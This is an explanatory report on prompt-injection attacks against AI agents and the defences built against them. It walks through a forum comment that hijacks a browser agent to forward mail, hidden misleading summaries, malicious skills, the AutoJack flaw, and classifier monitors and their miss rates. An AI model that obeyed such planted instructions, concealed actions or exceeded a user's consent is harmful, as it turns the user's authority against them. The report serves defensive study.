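*Manifest V3 Unveiled* tested how much the new format hindered malicious extensions. The researchers converted about 520 malicious extensions from version 2, using only fixed rules from the official documentation. Of these, 290, or 56 percent, could work under version 3 once the manifest declared which of the extension's files web pages could use. The test did not measure how many would have passed Google's review. An attacker willing to rewrite some code could probably have made more of the extensions work.

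## Attacks on AI agents that hold user authority, 2023 to 2026

Manifest V3 let Google's reviewers read all of an extension's code, but an attacker may not need any code to misuse an AI agent. The agent acts on text, so a comment on a web page can be enough to make it use its user's authority for the attacker.

### How chat models came to hold user authority

In early 2023 a chat model such as ChatGPT mostly produced text. If it suggested a command, the user had to copy and run it. Developers then began connecting models to tools. With function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, a developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up an order. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use. The developer's program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model can then request another function call.

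An AI agent can use only the tools its developer has listed for it. For coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which run on the programmer's own computer, those tools include the shell, so the agents can do almost anything a typed command can do. The agent built into an agentic browser can use the cookies that keep the user logged in to banks and mailboxes. Unless somebody restricts it, either kind of agent starts with its user's authority, as a Word macro does.

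The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, is a standard that agents use to discover and call external tools. Programs called MCP servers offer these tools, such as one that searches a company's database, and describe each one in text the model reads. Some servers run on other companies' computers, and others run on the user's own. A hostile server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which is called tool poisoning. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early research that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of MCP servers.

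Agent skills arrived in Claude Code in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. At startup the agent reads only a short description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a user's request matches the description, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it all the user's rights on the computer, with little further confirmation.

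In December 2025 the security research team Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that claimed to make GIF animations but, after that single approval, could also download and run ransomware without asking the user again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes this mismatch between what users approve and what skills do as the "consent gap".

### From a web page to the user's mailbox

In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from material the agent reads while working for its user. Researchers led by Kai Greshake demonstrated such attacks in 2023. The attacks work because a model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same conversation, and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. An agent can therefore follow instructions in a page even if its developer made no mistake, whereas a Firefox extension ran a page's text as code only through a developer's mistake.

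Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, which holds the conversation; the servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each separate from the others; and the wider internet.

Suppose the veterinary practice's office manager is logged in to her webmail in an agentic browser. She asks the agent to summarise a forum discussion about storing vaccines, and an attacker has posted a comment in that discussion.

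1. The agent fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation, including the comment. The attacker's words have crossed from the internet into the chat context.
2. The model treats the comment as part of its task. Here the attacker crosses the line between information and instructions, which no software enforces.
3. The agent opens her webmail. The browser attaches her login cookie, so the mail service takes the request for hers. A comment on one website has now led to a request to another, although browsers normally keep websites apart.
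4. The agent reads her messages. Their text passes from her mail account into the chat context, and from there to the servers of the company that runs the model.
5. The agent adds a rule to her account that forwards new mail to the attacker. This crosses from the chat context back into a website, with her authority.
6. The agent gives her an accurate summary of the vaccine discussion.

The mail service will keep forwarding her messages even if she never uses the agent again. The attack can fail at step 2, because AI companies train their models to ignore such text, but training only makes the attack less likely to succeed. At the other steps, the agent uses abilities that she might need for her own tasks.

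Some attackers plant instructions where an agent is right to expect them, and the agent mistakes who wrote them. Programmers leave directions for coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents ran malware after reading a planted file of this kind.

### Cross-site attacks return

In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported carrying out similar attacks on several agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure.

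The attacks resembled two old attacks on websites. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into another site's page, where it runs as if it were the site's own code. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker's page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the browser attaches the visitor's login cookie. Browser makers and web developers spent years building defences against both, chiefly on the same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can do with data from another. That policy does not restrict an agent that reads two sites and carries text between them.

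In one test, a document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. If the user asked for a summary, the agent was to say the document was about butterflies, so the summary would not have revealed the attack. In another test, a page made the agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information.

The researchers also got an agent to take a name from a service where the user was logged in and send it out. Restricting the agent to approved websites did not reliably prevent such leaks, because the researchers could hide the data in requests that the browser allowed.

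In one attack on Instagram, the attacker sent the user a direct message containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contact names or pieces of other conversations. It could send these to the attacker through Instagram's own chat, so isolating websites from each other would not have been enough to stop the attack. The same approach could work on any site that displays other people's writing.

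Trail of Bits showed that the attacks were possible in several browsers and found that the models' safety training was "not a real obstacle in practice". But it gave no success rates, and nobody can repeat the tests on products it did not name.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack it named AutoJack, which only required the model to open a web page. It targeted AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research prototype for building and testing groups of agents. AutoGen Studio runs on a developer's computer as a small local web server, much like the Korean banking software, and it can start MCP servers.

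Three weaknesses made the attack possible:

- **Origin check.** The part of the program that handled MCP connections accepted them only from the same computer. This would keep out a hostile site that the developer opened in an ordinary browser. But according to Microsoft, a page opened by an agent on that computer counted as local and passed.
- **Login check.** The program's login system skipped MCP connections because its designers expected the MCP code to do its own check, which it never did. Switching on a login therefore made no difference.
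- **Command.** The program took the command for starting an MCP server from the connection request itself. It did not check that the command would start an MCP server, so the request could name any program.

Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarised web pages and gave it the address of a hostile one. Within seconds of the page loading, the Windows calculator opened on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have run a different command with all the rights of the account running AutoGen Studio. Microsoft called the agent a confused deputy. The page had used the agent's position inside the computer and AutoGen Studio's ability to start programs.

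Few people were at risk. Microsoft fixed the source code and said the vulnerable part had never been in a release on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. But The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release versions there. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for them, so people who installed the program normally were safe. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

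The flaw matters more as an example of a common pattern. Many developer tools trust any connection from the same computer, on the assumption that strangers can only connect from other computers. An agent that browses the web breaks that assumption because it loads strangers' pages on the user's own computer.

### How many skills are malicious

With a skill, the user installs the attacker's instructions. Liu and colleagues tried to find out how often this happens. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, which list skills from public code repositories without vetting them. They then narrowed the collection down:

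1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and used a language model to find manipulative wording. This flagged 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 separately and together confirmed 157 as malicious.

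One of the 157 malicious skills was a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another handled email and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. The researchers counted 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills and found 84 percent of them in SKILL.md files and under 9 percent in executable scripts. A scanner that checks only code would miss most of them. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1 percent of the malicious skills, or about 85. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

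The 157 confirmed skills make up 0.16 percent of the 98,380. A month earlier, *Agent Skills in the Wild* had examined skills from the same two registries and flagged 8,126 of 31,132, or 26.1 percent, about 160 times the rate. The rates differ because the studies measured different things. The registries grew quickly in that month, but that growth could hardly explain so large a gap.

The 26.1 percent figure is the share of skills with at least one "vulnerability", which in the paper covers malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm. A skill could be counted for requesting more access than it needed, or for installing whatever version of a software library was newest. By the paper's own account, its method could not reliably separate malice from negligence. In one sample, the method flagged 67.4 percent of security-testing skills, many of which legitimately do what attackers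 do.

Detection errors do not explain the gap either. In a hand-checked sample, 86.7 percent of the flagged skills were flagged correctly, and the tool flagged 82.5 percent of the skills it should have. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 27 percent (26.1 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825).

The 0.16 percent figure is a lower bound because it counts only skills that the researchers saw misbehave. They rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9 percent of that sample were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, about 80 of the 4,130 would be missed attacks, raising the share to roughly 0.24 percent. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained code that runs only after a trigger, which did not occur during the 60-second test, so it may or may not be harmful. If all the flagged skills were malicious, the share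 would be 4.4 percent, plus any malicious skills among the 94,093 unflagged ones, which the researchers did not run.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* also reported that 5.2 percent of skills had a high-severity pattern "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This probably far overstates the share of skills that were malicious. The figure is also based on what the files contained, and when the later study ran the skills it had flagged, it could confirm malice in only 3.7 percent of them.

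Security companies have also published counts. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a report from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET examined about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. Both companies sell security products, and each applied its own criteria.

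| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any risky pattern, malicious or careless | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Patterns that match known attacks | 4.4% |
| ESET's count (vendor) | about 900,000 | Suspicious | 2.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
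| ESET's count (vendor) | about 900,000 | Malicious | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour seen in a test | 0.16% |

Estimates of the share of skills that are actually malicious range from 0.16 to 1.9 percent. Higher figures include skills that might be harmful. None of these figures accounts for how many people installed each skill. As with Chrome extensions, a few malicious skills that escape detection could still reach many users.

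### What scanners catch

Many of the reports from 2026 concern OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that became popular early in the year and has its own skill marketplace, ClawHub. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. In February, its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious skills among the more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills it had analysed. A third part of the series, published in October, covered 35,878 skills, according to VirusTotal's companion post *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). These are also a vendor's figures, and the skills people submit to a malware scanner are not a random sample, so they do not measure how common malicious skills are. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count from another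 vendor, Acronis.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 detection tools. They first gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources, but these were too alike for a fair test. Two accounts had published 81 percent of them, and 86.3 percent used the same trick of telling the agent that it first had to install a component, which looked trustworthy but was malware. Phishing emails and ClickFix pages give people much the same instruction.

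The researchers therefore generated another 3,214 malicious skills by inserting known kinds of attack into harmless ones. They kept a skill only if its attack worked when a real coding agent loaded it in a sandbox. Attacks through code passed this test 94.5 percent of the time, and prompt injections passed 75.8 percent of the time. Another 27 samples came from existing test sets, bringing the total to 3,944.

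The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4 percent of the attacks that used code, but did far worse on prompt injection. VirusTotal ranked at the top on the 703 skills from public sources and near the bottom on other parts of the benchmark, and the share of attacks it caught varied by as much as 66 percentage points. Older tools, made for software packages or for prompt injection alone, also did poorly. One flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

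Most of the benchmark is artificial, so a tool's overall score depends partly on which attacks the researchers chose to generate. VirusTotal's result on the public samples may be a better guide to what a user would have encountered in early 2026. But an attacker who knows that scanners are weak at detecting prompt injection has a good reason to switch to it.

### A skill that changed after its inspection

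A scanner can check only the content present at the time of the scan. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test that exploited this limit. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a skill that AIR built for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. The skill contained no malicious code. It included an instruction to follow the tool's online documentation, as many legitimate skills do, but the link led to a site that AIR controlled.

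AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it on Instagram. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all the scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. AIR then replaced the page behind the link. Agents that followed the new instructions sent AIR only their users' email addresses, because the company had made its test harmless, but a criminal could have asked for passwords.

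AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The count is AIR's own, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Hoppe checked part of the story against public GitHub records, including the review that accepted the skill. The file was still available on GitHub in late September.

Manifest V3's distinction between data and code is of little use for an agent, because a documentation page that the scanner classifies as data can contain commands that the model follows.

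Criminals have also altered skills after publication. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports a finding by the security company Zenity Labs that attackers copied existing skills and later added code that stole login details. Zenity counted 1.7 million downloads of one family of these skills, though not every download necessarily produced a victim. The skill marketplace ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner after the February reports, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there that the checks had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

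## Permissions, signing and sandboxes for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Scanning a skill before someone installs it does not reduce the agent's authority, so agent makers have also tried to control what an agent does while it runs. They have mostly used methods that vendors had already applied to macros, ActiveX controls and browser extensions, beginning with the consent prompt.

### Asking before each action

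At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk. The prompt also showed the exact command, whereas Word's macro bar did not indicate what a macro would do.

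Users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading. About half of command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

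To find out whether people noticed danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. At one point in each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check described below. The published totals imply these results:

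| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The same fatigue appeared in the browser-warning studies. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

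### Letting a classifier decide

In auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. A filter scans whatever the agent reads, such as a web page or a command's output. If the text looks like an attempt at prompt injection, the filter adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code allows it immediately if it only reads files or edits them inside the project folder.
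3. Other actions go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

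The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them cannot reach the classifier directly. It also withholds the agent's explanations, in case they make a bad action seem justified.

In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the full process blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5 percent, bringing back much of the interruption. But the second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6 percent to 17 percent on 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

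In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing actions themselves on important systems.

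Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October announced the same change for most of its other apps. It argues that auto mode only has to do better than people's actual reviewing, and the experiment with the testers supports this.

The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without the classifier, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about the classifier's effect.

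The same test gives better evidence for a similar feature, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When Codex ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

### File and network limits for coding agents

Both the prompt and the classifier judge actions one at a time, while a sandbox sets limits in advance and lets the agent work freely within them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the operating system lets commands change files only in the agent's working folder. It also restricts them to connecting to approved servers through a proxy (a program that relays their traffic) outside the sandbox.

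Each rule depends on the other. Without the network rule, a hijacked agent could send out any private file it can read. Without the file rule, it could change files that would help it escape the sandbox and reach the network. The rules also apply to any script or program the command starts, so the agent cannot avoid them by writing a program.

Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Users no longer had to approve commands that could do little harm, and the agent had less authority. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented. The sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) operate outside it.

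An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why fixed limits are useful even when a model is good at resisting injection. A researcher asked a colleague to run a prompt that looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude Code to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 trials. Its defences are designed to catch actions the user did not ask for, but here the instruction came from the user, much as in a ClickFix attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably stop such an attack.

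Most people who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, cannot be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore runs the code Cowork writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach a folder that the user selects, but the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The manager of the veterinary practice could put her client list and reminder letter in a separate folder and select only that folder. This resembles the sandbox that passed the macro its two files.

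An outside researcher showed a way around Cowork's network limit. A malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The virtual machine has to connect to that service, so its address was on the approved list, which in effect allowed everything the service could do for anybody. Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only requests carrying the login issued to that virtual machine. The virtual machine worked as intended, and Anthropic notes that across its products the failures were in parts it had written itself, not in the well-tested components.

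The programmer Simon Willison, who explained the Greasemonkey flaw in 2005, has long followed attacks on agents. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing this account, because sandbox makers seldom document their sandboxes well enough for others to judge how far to trust them.

### Separate Windows accounts for agents

In October 2025 Microsoft proposed giving agents their own Windows accounts, so that they would not automatically have all the user's rights. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that a user could then share files with an agent as they would with a family member with an account on the same computer.

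The first agent to use this was Copilot Actions, an experimental Microsoft agent that clicks and types in other programs. It works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Its actions appear under its own account, so an investigator can tell them apart from the user's. Microsoft also wants Windows to keep a tamper-evident log of agents' actions. The separate account is a step toward the restricted environment that Hopwood thought such a log needed.

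The feature is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the first version, once enabled, gave agents access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Preview versions from December 2025 ask for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, to always allow access, be asked every time or refuse.

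One choice covers all six folders. At the veterinary practice, this would work much like the permission manifest that listed the manager's Documents folder and so allowed access to the salary file but not to her mailbox or stored logins.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced a more precise system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). The developer lists the files and network addresses an agent or one of its tools may use, and Windows enforces the list. The code can run in a restricted process, which suits quick programming tasks, or in a session under a separate account, which also keeps it away from the user's screen and clipboard. The agent cannot change the list, so a hijacked agent cannot loosen its own restrictions the way Melissa lowered Word's security settings.

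MXC became generally available in October, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*. Agents that support it include Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, with support for Claude Code still to come. An agent that supports MXC may still be only partly confined. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes coding agents that run in the user's own session, while the commands they issue can run in containers.

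Companies are also getting a way to refuse agents they have not approved. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature, announced that November, that looks for agents on employees' computers. If it finds an unapproved one, the computer loses access to company data.

### Limiting an agent to certain websites

A file sandbox does little for an agent in a browser, because most of what an attacker wants is on websites the user has logged in to. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described Google's approach in December 2025. Chrome's agent, auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg.

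Suppose the practice manager asks the agent to compare vaccine refrigerators at two online shops and put the cheaper one in her basket.

1. A checking function decides which sites the task needs. The design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The function does not see any web pages, so text on a page cannot influence it directly.
2. The planning model reads the shops' pages and proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to basket".
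3. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the manager's request and can veto it. It receives only a description of the action, without the text of the page.
4. Before a purchase or a message, Chrome is meant to stop and ask her. It also asks before it uses a saved password or opens a banking or medical site.

If a customer review on one of the pages tells the agent to open the user's webmail, the planning model may be fooled, but the checking function should refuse because buying a refrigerator does not require webmail. Chrome draws up something like a permission manifest after the user makes a request, which deals with the problem Christodorescu and colleagues raised. The function relies partly on a model to judge what is relevant, so it can make mistakes. Parker gives no figures for how often the design stops an attack.

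Google at first built only the list of sites where the agent could act, and left for later the list of sites it could only read. An independent test suggests that the missing list mattered. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven agentic browsers for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). (Roesner had earlier led the work on granting access through buttons.) They considered a page that displays part of another site in a frame. The same-origin policy prevents the page from reading what is in the frame, but it does not prevent the agent from reading it.

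They completed such an attack on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet would have allowed it if an attacker had managed to inject instructions into the agent. Chrome lacked the read-only list that Google had designed to hide unrelated frames from the model. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

For companies, Google adds that an agent gets no access to data that its employee could not open (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). This rule is useful, but it still permits everything the employee is authorized to do, so protection against a hijacked agent has to come mainly from the limits on sites.

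### Signatures, directories and what they miss

Microsoft has also brought back code signing, requiring agents that integrate with Windows to carry a signature from a trusted source so that it can block any that misbehave. As with ActiveX, signing helps mainly against publishers already known to be malicious.

Windows also has a registry of MCP servers, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. Since December 2025, preview versions of Windows have by default run registered connectors inside the agent workspace and asked the user before letting an agent use them. Administrators can control access to the registry, according to Microsoft (2025). These restrictions go further than ActiveX signing did, because even an approved connector runs with limited access.

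Other directories check different things. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, requires a publisher to prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. It left scanning the server's code to others. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory both before and after approving them. ClawHub scans skills for malware.

Continuing review matters because a company that runs an MCP server on its own computers can change what the server does at any time. A user can inspect a locally installed program and keep the same version, but has no copy of a remote server to inspect. Anthropic advises people to treat any connector outside its directory as untrusted and to test it with made-up data first.

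Late in 2026, much of what agents use still had no such checks. People could install a skill directly from a public code repository, even though no one was required to review or sign it. A signature on a connector also doesn't cover the material it retrieves, so a GitHub connector can pass every check and still return a project description containing an attacker's instructions.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

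Some researchers assume that an attacker will eventually get a model to follow a malicious instruction, and ask how to prevent serious harm when that happens. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out.

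The agent that summarised a forum discussion for the manager read a stranger's comment, and it could also open her mail and set up a forwarding rule. If any one of these three had been missing, the attacker could not have obtained her messages. People can therefore check a set of tools for this combination before connecting them, even if they don't know how well the model resists injection.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule that autumn, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) took up in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

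- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files, which can do harm even if no data leaves the system.

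The manager could follow the rule by reading the forum in a session with no access to her mail. Her mail is harder to handle because anyone can send her a message, so an agent that reads her inbox already has the first two properties. If it also answers her clients, it has the third, and under the rule she would have to supervise it. That brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading. Keeping to two properties does not guarantee safety, since an agent with no private data could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete a shared calendar.

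### An email task in CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system designed for tasks that need all three properties. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen little progress toward a robust solution in two and a half years, and that this paper was an exception.

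CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Suppose the manager asks, "Find the delivery date in the latest email from our vaccine supplier and send it to Maria." Maria is the head nurse, and her address is in the manager's contacts.

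First, the privileged model reads the request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program. In simplified form, it might be:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
date = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
send_email(to="Maria", body=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email`. The privileged model has already completed its plan and does not see the email's contents.

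On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and looks for the date. If an attacker has added a sentence telling the agent to forward the client list to a stranger, the sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot open the client list or send anything. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `date`.

The interpreter also attaches a label to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the label records where the value came from and who may read it. The label on `date` shows that it came from the supplier's email. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. Maria's name came from the manager's own request, so the policy can let the message go to her. (Hardy's compiler had no such record of whose authority lay behind a request.)

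The labels matter more if the manager asks for the client list to go to "the address in the supplier's email", because the recipient then comes from text that an attacker could have written. A policy can forbid sending private data to such an address. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can then block the message or prompt the user. The user can still make the wrong decision, but the prompt concerns one unusual action and can show exactly what is suspicious about it.

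CaMeL cannot ensure that untrusted text is true, so an attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false date, which Maria would receive. If the plan includes a choice, such as alerting Maria only if the delivery is late, the attacker can also affect which step runs. But nothing in the email can add a step to the plan, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

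### What CaMeL can and cannot do

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an unprotected agent completed 84 percent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks.

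This design cannot handle tasks in which the untrusted text has to determine what to do. If the manager says, "Do whatever the supplier asks in her latest email," the privileged model cannot write a plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this problem and a related one, in which the quarantined model has too little context about the task to find the right information. If it could send questions to the privileged model, an attacker might put instructions in them.

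This loss matters, since people delegate such tasks to assistants every day. But no system can make this kind of request entirely safe, because the manager has given her authority to whoever wrote the email.

### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further gap when several agents work together. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

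Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries data together with its labels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

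Separate protection had already stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, so the last step barely changes the figures. The three-agent demonstration is stronger evidence that the gap needs closing, because an attacker who knew about the gap would target it.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The aim is to let software check a plan before it runs, including whether required steps will eventually happen.

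These ideas are harder to apply to coding agents. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control in the style of CaMeL, along with Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use and how. On tasks that agents carried out with shell commands, neither reduced attacks by a clearly measurable amount, though the paper cautions that this result may not apply to the full CaMeL system, which it did not test. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which this was measured. The only added defence that helped measurably worked through the model itself. A single shell command can read, change and send files, which probably makes it much harder to control than a tool that only sends email.

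### The cost of restriction

The main objection to all these limits is that people want agents precisely because they can handle tasks nobody specified in advance. Some researchers who favour restriction accept this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other companies and universities. They propose patterns that restrict agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", and they consider the added security worth the loss of generality.

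Makers of agents mostly reply that the right limit removes little that the task needs. Microsoft's announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* rejects the choice between giving agents unrestricted access and blocking them. In its example, an agent updating a website needs to change the site's files and perhaps read the server's settings, but if it decides that changing those settings would be quicker, the container stops it. According to Millward, an agent that meets such a limit will be able to explain what it could not do, ask for access or try another way.

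Anthropic argues that limits can make an agent more useful because people are willing to leave a confined agent working alone. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. People who adopt such a feature early may be more productive anyway, so the figure does not show how much auto mode contributed. Peters-Gill and colleagues offer more direct evidence on their own system, multi-CaMeL. It made agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

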